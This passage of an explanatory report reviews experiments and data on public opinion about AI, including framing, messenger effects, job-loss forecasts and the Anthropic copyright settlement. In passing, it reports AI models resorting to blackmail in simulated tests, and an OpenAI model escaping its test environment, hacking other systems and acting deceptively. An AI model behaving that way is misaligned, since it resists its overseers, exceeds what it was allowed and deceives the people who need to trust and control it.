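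A factor well above 1 is evidence of an effect, a factor well below 1 is evidence of no effect, and a factor near 1 is inconclusive. When the factor is below 1, researchers usually invert the fraction to get a factor in favour of no effect. If that factor is 7, someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the chance of no effect at 7/8, or about 88%. When Hou and colleagues combined the articles on both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of 13 outcomes, including AI's impact on society and fear of losing control of AI, and was inconclusive for the other.

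The text about AI's dangers did change some opinions. It combined excerpts from an overview of catastrophic risks, a news story about Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of AI models resorting to blackmail in simulated tests, so part of the warning came from a promoter of AI. Afterwards people had a lower opinion of AI's impact on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing (a factor of about 37). Their expectations about AI replacing workers hardly changed (a factor of 7 in favour of no change).

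A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change, so 147,000 means that opinions almost certainly moved, but they may not have moved far. The evidence on the danger text is also weaker than the rest of the study, because the researchers compared its 97 readers only with their own earlier answers, without a control group. Some may have given gloomier answers the second time because they had guessed the study's purpose. The questions on safety testing also differed before and after the reading, so the second set may have drawn more sceptical answers regardless of the text. The researchers included the danger text mainly to check that one session could change opinions at all.

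Pictures may have as little effect on support for AI as humanlike verbs. An earlier American experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, showed participants images of menacing film robots, images of ordinary household assistants, or no image, and found no effect on support. A sentence promising social progress produced more support than one warning of danger, but only by about four percentage points.

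### News about jobs, energy and extinction

Many researchers say they are studying "framing" when they give one group a text about AI's benefits and another a text about its dangers. But the two texts contain different facts, so readers may change their opinions because they learned something. That would be an information effect, and if the facts are true, it would support the substantive explanation better than the reputational one.

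In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain in November 2025. Each watched a video of about two minutes. One summarised research on how AI raises productivity, another summarised research on how it may displace workers, and a third, for the control group, listed neutral facts about AI companies. The videos had the same narrator and a similar style, so tone is less likely to explain the results.

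The video about displaced workers lowered managers' intention to adopt AI or argue for it at work by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of those who saw it scored below the control group's average. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Before watching, over 70% of the managers felt positively about AI, and only 13% expected it mainly to replace workers.

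This result casts some doubt on Schmidt and Altman's proposal that the industry explain AI's benefits better. But the managers may have ignored the good news because they already knew it. Most of their teams used AI every week, and the productivity video did make managers whose teams used AI little more willing to argue for it. People who know less about AI than these managers might therefore respond more to good news.

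After the job video told them that AI can replace workers, managers planned to use less AI and also lowered their staffing intentions, by 0.2 standard deviations. The drop in staffing intentions was unexpected, because managers who planned to employ fewer people might have planned to use more AI in their place. Merritt and colleagues suggest that the managers wanted to preserve the status quo. Or the video may have made them gloomier about the future in general, in which case part of their loss of enthusiasm for AI came from a change of mood rather than a considered response to the evidence.

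Bad news also had more effect than good in a May 2024 US experiment with about 3,000 people. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, others read one on its risks, and a control group read only a definition of AI. The researchers then asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. The article on benefits raised the average rating by 0.40 points, and the article on risks lowered it by 0.80.

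In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans a short text about AI saving energy, a short text about AI consuming energy, or no text. They then asked whether AI would be good or bad for the environment, on a scale from −100 to 100. The group given no text averaged 8.5. The text about saving energy raised the average by 20.5 points, and the text about consuming energy lowered it by 29.4.

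The negative text also affected opinions on subjects it did not discuss. People who read it were 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, while the positive text had no clear effect on that view. The positive text did, however, shift people's preferences about 11 points towards AI-enabled thermostats and raise their willingness to pay for a chatbot subscription by 8 points. The negative text had no clear effect on either. Advertising AI's benefits might therefore attract customers without reassuring the public much. The two texts are not fully comparable, because the positive one dealt mostly with energy-saving technology for buildings and the negative one with AI in general.

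Stories about extinction most closely match the warnings that Krugman blames for the public's fear. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would all sound alike.

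The extinction headlines slightly increased people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They had no consistent effect on worry about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, people rated AI's ability to cause such harms 0.18 points higher after reading about extinction, but in the third the increase was smaller and no longer significant after correction for multiple hypothesis tests. People thought present harms were more likely than extinction, whatever they had read.

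Krugman is therefore right that talk of catastrophe can frighten people, but a few headlines had only a modest effect, mostly on a fear that few critics of AI put first. Groups that want to mobilise the public have reached a similar conclusion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

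Amodei's forecasts about office jobs could have done more damage than his warnings about extinction, since the managers responded strongly to the video about displaced workers. But that video reported research, and a chief executive's prediction may be either more or less convincing than research.

### A different name on the same message

Brodeur and colleagues also varied the stated source of the text on energy, telling half of the people who received a text that it came from a scientist and the other half that it came from a journalist. The first two columns give the change in expected environmental impact, in points, compared with people who read nothing.

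| Text | From a scientist | From a journalist | Difference between messengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 | 0.3 |
| AI consumes energy | −28.4 | −30.4 | 2.1 |

Changing the content from negative to positive moved the average by about 50 points, while changing the messenger moved it by at most about 2. The messenger had a significant effect on only one of the many other outcomes, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge. With so many comparisons, chance alone could easily produce one such result.

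Messengers may still matter. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority, and neither messenger stood to make money from AI. Replacing a scientist with Sam Altman would be a far larger change. Scientists' authority may itself be persuasive. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI*, published in the journal *Science Communication* in February 2026, reports two experiments in which telling people about a scientific consensus increased their support for AI. Such a message combines a source with information, because scientists' agreement is itself evidence.

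The missing experiment would put Altman's name on some copies of a statement about jobs and an economist's on others. It would need to test both a promise and a warning, because an executive's name might affect them differently. People may dismiss Altman when he says AI will create jobs, since he profits if they believe it, but take him more seriously when he says his own product will destroy jobs.

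The nearest thing to such a test comes from focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August 2026 to find persuasive arguments for AI safety rules. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each passage. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a first script that cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the three men with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems, and acted deceptively. Few participants had heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to them.

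This suggests that an event persuades people better than an executive's opinion, at least when the opinion is a warning. The result is far from proof, because Engagious didn't assign the scripts at random and changed other passages between the rounds. The second script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made it more credible. Engagious tested an optimistic script too, and participants didn't believe many of its claims about longer lives, more food and a richer economy. If those reactions are typical, Amodei has reason to think that people would dismiss an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer.

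### What a company says and what it does

It is hard to separate what a company says about AI from what it does in polls, but an experiment can vary the two independently. In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) told 401 Americans about a fictional health insurer whose policy covered less than they had hoped. Some read that the insurer claimed to use AI, and others that it claimed not to. They then learned whether the claim was true, rated the company, and said how likely they would be to renew their policy.

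People judged an insurer that secretly used AI more harshly than one that truthfully said it didn't, and felt more betrayed by it. An insurer that falsely boasted of using AI did no worse than one that truthfully said it used AI. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla conclude that consumers forgive boasting, which they have come to expect, but resent concealment.

The same results could arise if people disliked every lie equally and also disliked insurers using AI. Suppose they take off one point for lying and one for using AI:

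| The insurer | Points lost for lying | Points lost for using AI | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies using AI, truthfully | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denies using AI, falsely | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Claims to use AI, truthfully | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Claims to use AI, falsely | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The experiment found that the false denial lowered the company's rating by two points more than the honest one, while the false boast lowered it no more than the honest claim. This pattern would fit people punishing both the dishonesty and the AI. On either interpretation, the same denial got a worse rating when the company's behaviour didn't match it, so the wording alone can't account for the rating.

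### Elon Musk and Tesla's sales

Experiments on messengers usually measure stated opinions, but Musk's entry into politics offers evidence about what people buy. In October 2022 he bought Twitter, where he laid off much of the staff and relaxed the moderation of extreme posts. He later gave about $300 million to Republican candidates and helped Trump's administration cut the federal government. Between August 2021 and March 2025, the share of Democrats with a negative view of him rose from 28% to 92%. Democrats had been much more likely than Republicans to buy Teslas.

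Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025), in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, estimated how many sales this cost Tesla. Musk's politics were not randomly assigned, so they compared monthly car registrations in American counties with different shares of Democratic voters. Ageing models and new competitors should have hurt Tesla in every county, whereas dislike of Musk's politics should have hurt it most where Democrats live. They could therefore divide the change in the gap between Democratic and Republican counties into two parts:

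change in the gap = change due to the car market + change due to Musk

Only the second part matters here, so the researchers had to remove the first. They couldn't assume that the gap would otherwise have stayed constant, because it had been widening before October 2022 as Tesla grew more popular in Democratic counties. In one method, they assumed that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line. If the gap had been growing by one car a year and then began to shrink by one car a year, Musk's effect after a year would be two cars. In the other method, they used sales of other electric and hybrid cars to estimate how Tesla's sales would otherwise have changed.

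The two methods gave similar results. Without Musk's political activity, Tesla would have sold between 1 million and 1.26 million more cars in the United States from October 2022 to April 2025, which is 67% to 83% more than it did sell. Industry analysts doubted this, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). Their doubts are understandable, because the estimate implies sales of roughly a million cars a year, and Tesla's best year had been about 671,000. Gillingham replied that Tesla could have produced the extra cars. Even a loss half as large would show that a promoter can greatly damage demand for a product that has not become any worse.

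For almost every Tesla that went unsold because of Musk, somebody bought another electric or hybrid car, and competitors' sales of such cars rose by 17% to 22%. Buyers had turned against Tesla, not electric cars. By analogy, somebody who dislikes Altman can switch from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini, which would hurt OpenAI without adding to opposition to AI. The analogy fails for people who distrust every AI company, since they have nobody to switch to.

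In the Tesla case, buyers were reacting to years of Musk's public conduct. That conduct didn't change the cars, so the substantive explanation doesn't fit the losses, but Tesla couldn't have avoided them with better advertising either.

### The word "AI" on a product

The term "artificial intelligence" puts some shoppers off. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) reports a series of experiments led by Mesut Cicek, a marketing researcher there. In one, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that were identical except that only one included the term. People were consistently less keen on the products described as using AI, and they had less "emotional trust" in them. In another test, with about 200 people, "AI-powered" products did worse than "high tech" ones, according to Fortune (2024).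 Emotional trust and willingness to buy were lower for products that people considered risky, such as cars.

Labels also change what people do online. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* describes a field test in which labelled AI advertisements attracted about 31.5% fewer clicks than unlabelled ones made by people. Some of that difference could be due to the images themselves, but people also rated identical images lower when they knew AI had made them. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes a similar fall in responses to AI-generated posts. Readers reacted differently when AI had only enhanced a post, because they could still see what a person had contributed.

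An AI label may have little effect beyond the content it is attached to. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 people a news article about a proposed policy and told some of them that AI had produced it. Those people thought the article was less accurate and were less interested in the policy. But they supported the policy as much as everyone else and were no more worried about misinformation in general.

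People also mind AI much more in some uses than in others. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) had 1,491 Americans read about advances in medicine, language and dating, with one group reading about AI and the other about science that didn't involve it. Trust in the AI advances was lower than trust in the non-AI advances by 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in dating. These figures can't measure the effect of the AI label, because the two groups read about different things. In dating, for example, the AI text was about chatbots that act as romantic partners and the other was about the brain chemistry of love. But the small gap in medicine counts against the idea that people distrust anything associated with AI.

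The word "AI" may have given shoppers information as well as affecting their feelings, even though the two descriptions of the television gave the same facts about its features. A shopper might reasonably infer that a television with AI will collect more data about her, or that an "AI-powered" car will make mistakes a driver wouldn't. If shoppers made such inferences, even wrong ones, their reaction was not purely a framing effect.

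Either way, companies can do little with the finding. They could leave the word out, but the people who read about the insurer were harshest on the company that had hidden its use of AI. European law has also required companies to label certain AI-made content since August 2026.

### From one session to years of exposure

The table sorts the main results by what the researchers changed. It lists the label under framing because the description was otherwise identical, although the label may also convey information.

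| Kind of effect | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Humanlike or plain language (Hou and colleagues) | Evidence of no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes |
| Framing | "Artificial intelligence" in a product description (Washington State University) | Less willingness to buy |
| Source | Scientist or journalist (Brodeur and colleagues) | At most about 2 points' difference in expected environmental impact, on a 200-point range |
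| Information | AI saves or consumes energy (Brodeur and colleagues) | Up 21 or down 29 points on the same range |
| Information | AI may displace workers (Merritt and colleagues) | Intention to adopt AI down 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations |
| Information | AI may cause extinction (Hoes and Gilardi) | Belief that it could up by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale |

All these studies measured people's answers soon after they had read or watched something, and such effects can fade. The managers' answers suggest that the effects do fade, or that other experiences offset them. If every two-minute report of displaced workers permanently lowered enthusiasm by 0.4 standard deviations, ten reports would lower it by 4, and almost no manager would still be positive about AI. Yet by November 2025, after years of such reports, more than 70% of them were. It would therefore be wrong to multiply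 the effect of one message by the number of messages people have seen.

Experiments can also miss effects that build up slowly. By 2026 the people in both of Hou and colleagues' groups had probably come across hundreds of articles about machines that think. The experiment measured the effect of a few more pages, and it couldn't detect any effect the earlier articles had already had on both groups. Hou and colleagues accept that repeated exposure might matter even though a single session didn't. Likewise, if Altman's and Amodei's statements have shaped opinion since 2023, the control group in any future experiment will have heard them too.

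People outside a laboratory also hear several sides. A resident who reads a developer's leaflet about a data centre may have heard her neighbour's objections that morning, and may talk to him again before the council votes. Most of the experiments gave each person a single message with no reply, so they probably overstate the effect of both good and bad news. On the other hand, someone about to vote on a data centre may read about it more carefully than someone paid by a researcher to do so.

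The Tesla estimate is the only one of these results that covers years, and the effect grew throughout the period. By early 2025, Tesla's monthly sales would have been about 150% higher without that effect. But Musk kept giving people new reasons to dislike him, so the growth doesn't show that repeating one message would have had the same result.

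## Whether fears for jobs rest on events or on executives' predictions

Most Americans expect AI to destroy jobs, though economists have so far found few job losses caused by it. Executives' predictions probably don't fully explain this fear, because about three-quarters of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs even before the most famous of those predictions. The fear may also rest partly on events, since employers seem to be hiring fewer young people for the kinds of work that AI does well.

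### What executives forecast and what they took back

In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that he wanted companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" the danger. He gave the interview after a day on stage promoting Anthropic's newest models. He also suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on what AI companies earn each time someone uses a model, and admitted that this was against his own economic interest. This is only weak evidence against Krugman's view that executives made such forecasts to attract money, since suggesting a tax commits him to nothing.

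Other executives made similar predictions. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that Meta and its rivals would probably have AI that year that could write code like a mid-level engineer. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted that AI could automate most white-collar work within 18 months (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*). Altman said in June 2025 that "a lot of jobs will go away", though he expected people to find new ones. Jensen Huang disagreed and thought AI would not change the number of jobs.

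Altman and Amodei both softened their forecasts in May 2026. Altman said he had been "pretty wrong" and was "delighted to be wrong", because fewer entry-level office jobs had disappeared than he had expected. He still thought he had been right to raise the risk. Amodei suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% will expand to fill people's time and make them about ten times as productive.

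Under Amodei's newer argument, whether workers keep their jobs depends on how much more people buy when something gets cheaper. Suppose AI lets one accountant do the work of ten, and the price of accounting falls. All the accountants could keep their jobs if customers then bought ten times as much accounting, but half would lose them if customers bought only five times as much.

Amodei's softer tone lasted about a month. In June he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (2026). In the same week that Altman withdrew his warnings, another Anthropic co-founder, Chris Olah, had told a Vatican conference that AI might displace human labour "at very large scale", according to Axios' *OpenAI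 and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). The industry therefore never stopped warning about jobs. Opposition to AI didn't ease in the autumn of 2026, but this is weaker evidence about the warnings' influence than it would be if they had stopped.

### Unemployment and layoffs

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, eighteen months after Amodei's forecast. Reaching even the bottom of his range would take about 10 million more unemployed people in a labour force of roughly 170 million. The rate somewhat understates the weakness of the job market. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that it fell that month because people left the labour market, while employers shed 6,000 jobs. The labour force had shrunk by a million in a year, but counting all of those people as unemployed would raise the rate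 only to about 4.6%.

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, points out that this count leaves out hiring freezes and workers who leave and aren't replaced. Using its own model, Goldman estimated that AI's net effect on the industries that use it most was a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. Over a year, that comes to less than 0.1% of the labour force.

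Goldman also estimates that construction employment connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. These gains don't simply offset the losses, because the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished, and a graphic designer who loses her job can't easily start wiring a data centre.

Layoffs that companies blame on AI are a poor measure of what AI has done, because the count depends on what companies choose to announce. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counted a record 38,579 such layoffs in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. A drop that large cannot reflect a decline in AI's ability to do office work. In November the share of layoffs blamed on AI jumped to 28%, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). That would be about 21,000 cuts, and consumer-goods makers and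 insurers had also begun citing AI. Some of this movement is chance, because a few large layoffs can change a month's total considerably.

The total number of announced job cuts doesn't show whether the fears rest on events either. It was 41% lower in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), but more than half of the decline came from government, where cuts had been unusually heavy in 2025. Technology companies announced 16% more cuts than the year before.

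Employers have several reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of the evidence by Stanford economists, suggests that some are cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Others want to free up cash to invest in AI. Meta, for example, laid off nearly 8,000 people after projecting at least $125 billion of spending on AI in 2026. Companies that sell AI can also advertise their software by claiming that it replaced their own staff.

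These cases support different sides of the dispute. If a company over-hired and uses AI as an excuse, its announcement makes people fear AI for something it did not do, and better communication would remove that fear. If a company dismisses people to pay for data centres, they have lost their jobs because of AI, even though no machine does their work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that counts the job cuts, said in April that the money for those roles is going to AI, whether or not AI is replacing the jobs themselves.

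Comparing workers exposed to AI with other workers avoids relying on companies' explanations. An occupation is "exposed" if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks. SIEPR found that unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, unemployment should have risen more in the exposed group. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reached the same conclusion in July 2026 with a measure based on what people use Claude for. He does not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. His conclusion contradicts Anthropic's chief executive, although the company may welcome a reassuring result.

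AI may still be reducing the number of jobs in some occupations. Goldman's economists think it is holding back employment in customer service, marketing, graphic design and some technology jobs. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman's analysts also saw effects spreading beyond technology companies to finance, telecommunications and administrative services by late October. McCrory notes that the government expects slower growth in customer-support jobs through 2034. But Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued in a blog post that AI was making call centres expand, because companies serve more customers when each call costs less. Age may explain part of the disagreement. SIEPR reports that employment of young customer-service representatives in America has fallen since ChatGPT's launch, while employment of older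 ones has held steady or grown.

### Young people who were never hired

The clearest sign of harm is among people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used records from ADP, a company that runs other firms' payrolls. They compared how many people aged 22 to 25 worked in more and less exposed occupations. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have reached 110% of their starting level, but they reached only 89%:

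1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

About half of this 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that AI eliminated 19% of young people's jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young people grew mostly because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs.

Other changes affected young office workers at about the same time. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and the higher rates made it more expensive for companies to expand. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Remote work may also have made beginners less attractive to employers, because beginners learn more slowly away from their colleagues. If these changes affected occupations exposed to AI the most, young people in those occupations would have fallen behind even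 without AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to remove the effects of these causes. They left out technology firms and all computer occupations, which should have eliminated most of the effect of over-hiring in that industry, but the gap remained. It also remained when they adjusted for remote work and for how strongly the rise in interest rates affected different jobs. Another version of the analysis accounted for changes in each firm's overall hiring. An insurer that cuts back because borrowing is expensive should hire fewer young claims analysts and fewer young caretakers, so only a difference between the two counts as possible evidence of AI's effect. These estimates still showed a gap in the same direction, but varied more with the details of the method.

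The gap grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, well after interest rates had peaked. It was also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where AI mostly assists people. High interest rates don't obviously explain either the timing or the difference between occupations.

Sceptics also have evidence about timing. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that exposed workers' risk of unemployment began to rise before ChatGPT launched, when AI could not have been the cause. SIEPR cites two more papers that found hiring for exposed occupations declined after the Federal Reserve acted but before ChatGPT existed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some trends started early, that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They say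 their results do not prove that AI was the cause.

SIEPR suggests a way to reconcile these findings. When Brynjolfsson's team added more controls in an earlier version of their work, the decline among entry-level workers became noticeable only in 2024. The decline before then may therefore have had other causes, and AI, which was far more capable and widely used by 2024, may explain more of the later decline.

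A different source of data supports a role for AI. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses the government survey behind the unemployment rate. It updates each occupation's exposure to AI with each generation of the technology, from chatbots to agents that carry out tasks on their own, to check whether occupations lost young workers as AI became better at their tasks. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of workers under 30 in an occupation fell by about 8% for each standard deviation increase in its exposure. The unemployment rate of young workers in these occupations did not rise, which again suggests that fewer entered them.

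This helps explain why graduates can be angry while national unemployment stays near 4%. Someone who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop counts as employed, and no company announced laying her off. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, but AI may not be responsible for all of it. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, describes a "low hire, low fire" economy, which is hardest on people looking for a first job.

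### Who expects to lose a job

In Gallup's 2026 survey, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs over the next ten years. The share was 73% in 2025 and 75% before that, so Amodei's forecast can explain at most a few points of it. Similarly, YouGov found that 63% expected fewer jobs in February 2026, about the same as in September 2025, even though Amodei had published an essay in January calling AI a "general labor substitute for humans".

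The forecasts may still have made the fear stronger. Someone who once thought AI would eliminate a few jobs may now expect mass unemployment, and Gallup would record the same answer both times. Executives and others had also predicted job losses before 2025, so the earlier surveys don't show what people would have thought if nobody in the industry had raised the subject.

Workers worry less about their own jobs than about other jobs in their industry. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the share of workers who feared losing their own job to AI rose from 5% in December 2024 to 10% in December 2025, but 60% expected AI to bring layoffs or reduce the workforce in their industry. In trade, manufacturing and transport, 3% feared losing their own job, while 65% expected cuts in their industry. People who feel safe at work but expect cuts elsewhere probably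 got that idea from the news or other people, though some may be too confident about their own jobs.

If fear comes from what AI can do, people whose work it can do should be more afraid. For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,000 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026 and asked how likely they were to lose their jobs to AI within two years. *What is Work For?* (2026) compares white-collar workers with manual and service workers and covers the next ten years.

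| Measure of fear | More exposed (%) | Less exposed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average expected chance of losing one's job to AI, by occupation (Hartley and colleagues) | 21 | 16 |
| Same question, people who use AI at work and people who don't (Hartley and colleagues) | 25 | 18 |
| Share concerned about AI replacing their job, white-collar workers and manual or service workers (*What is Work For?*) | 40 | 29 |

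Workers whose jobs are more exposed to AI worry more, but that doesn't rule out the executives' influence. Amodei named white-collar jobs, so an office worker who believed him had more reason to be frightened than a plumber did. Differences within the same kind of work are more informative. Hartley and colleagues found that among workers in the same broad occupation and demographic group, those who used AI more rated their chance of losing their job to it higher, by 3.2 percentage points for each extra ten hours of use a week. The more fearful users were more likely to use it for programming or mathematics, and the less fearful for writing. Hartley and colleagues conclude that people learn how much of their job AI could do by using it, although frightened workers may also use it more to keep up.

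In 2023, Pew Research Center found that workers in industries more exposed to AI saw less risk to their jobs. Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that by early 2026, more exposed workers in Gallup's surveys saw more risk than less exposed workers, and the gap had begun to widen. Pew and Gallup asked different questions, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. AI had become much better at office work in the meantime, but Amodei and others had also spent a year telling office workers that it would replace them.

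Some of the Boston Fed's results don't fit the idea that people judge the danger by what AI can do. In leisure services, 21% feared for their jobs, though much of that work is physical or social. The survey covered only about 1,300 households, so the figure for a single industry could be quite inaccurate. Among people who had used AI, about 6% of those who felt it had made them much more productive feared for their jobs, about the same share as among those who felt it had done nothing for them. The share was highest, at 21%, among those who were neutral about whether it had made them more productive. The Boston Fed's economists think these people may feel they are falling behind.

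Workers' fears also vary with how their employers treat them. Makridis found that employees who strongly agreed that their organisation cared about them, or that they felt respected at work, were six to seven percentage points less likely to fear that AI would take their jobs. That is a sizeable difference, given that about 19% of all workers thought such a loss at least somewhat likely. It suggests that better communication from workers' own bosses, rather than from Altman, would reduce some of the fear. But bosses who treat people with respect may also be less likely to fire them, in which case the employees are right to feel safer.

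### How much a low unemployment rate can prove

There is a strong case that warnings of imminent mass unemployment go beyond what the data so far support. The average worker in Hartley and colleagues' survey put the chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20%. If that were accurate, more than 30 million Americans would lose their jobs to AI by 2028. Goldman found 208,000 announced layoffs in three and a half years, and Hartley and colleagues detected no statistically significant effect of AI on layoffs or vacancies in exposed occupations. The average exaggerates how widespread the fear is, because about half of workers put their own risk below 5%, but the warnings still found an audience.

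Gallup, however, asked about the next ten years, and one month's unemployment rate can't show that a fear about the next decade is wrong. Amodei's deadline is May 2030. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Goldman expects AI to displace about one worker in eleven and found that companies have historically waited for downturns to make layoffs due to automation. If that happens again, the losses will look small until the next recession. Anyone could use this argument to defend a failed forecast indefinitely, but Amodei's forecast can at least be tested because it has a deadline.

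Some reasons for long-term worry have nothing to do with publicity. AI products in 2022 could answer questions, while the newest agents carry out whole tasks. Goldman's latest report found that only 25% of American workplaces were using AI, so most of its effect on jobs may be still to come. Businesses are also adopting it slightly faster than they had predicted six months earlier. The public has noticed that AI has improved. Gallup found that fewer people than in 2023 thought AI was worse than humans at driving or at giving financial and medical advice.

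Even large-scale displacement wouldn't necessarily prove the 79% right, because people who lose one job can find another. David Solomon, Goldman's chief executive, points out that American employment has grown by 145% since 1962, through several waves of automation. That is a good reason to doubt that AI will permanently reduce the number of jobs, unless it learns the new jobs as quickly as people create them. But workers can be right to worry about their own prospects even if total employment doesn't fall. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that workers who lose a job to AI take about five weeks longer to find another, and that those aged 35 and over suffer most.

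To work out how much of this fear is reputational, we have to imagine spokesmen who were better liked but still honest. If they had said that unemployment might reach 20% within a few years, they would have stressed how uncertain that was. They would still have had to say that AI was improving quickly, that firms seemed to be hiring fewer beginners for jobs exposed to AI, and that nobody knew how many jobs would go in the next ten years. That might have calmed some experienced workers who expected to be out of work by 2028, but it would have done little to reassure graduates.

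## Copyright and the use of AI in creative work

Writers, artists and musicians fear for their jobs too, but they have a further complaint, that companies used their work to build software that competes with them. The companies largely do not dispute that they copied the work, but say that the copying was lawful and that the public benefits.

Companies build language models from text they have downloaded from websites, scanned from printed books or, in some cases, taken from pirate libraries. They train the model to predict each word or part of a word from what comes before it, adjusting its internal numbers until the predictions improve. The finished model doesn't store a collection of books, though it can sometimes reproduce passages, and it can write a story or a product description in seconds. Companies train image and music generators on pictures and recordings. They mostly used all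 this material without asking or paying the people who made it. A customer who once hired an illustrator may now use a generator instead.

This complaint raises a legal question (was the copying lawful?), an economic one (do creators lose income?) and a moral one (did the companies owe them a choice?). The answers can differ. A translator could lose clients to a model trained only on licensed text, while a poet whose book was used for training without permission might lose no sales. The translator would be objecting to an effect of AI, and the poet to a company's conduct.

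### Anthropic's pirated library

American law allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, under a doctrine called fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for it. A use is more likely to qualify if it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

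The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on their books was fair use, but that keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library" was not. According to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), a trial over the piracy could have cost the company hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic instead agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest known settlement of an American copyright case, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026.

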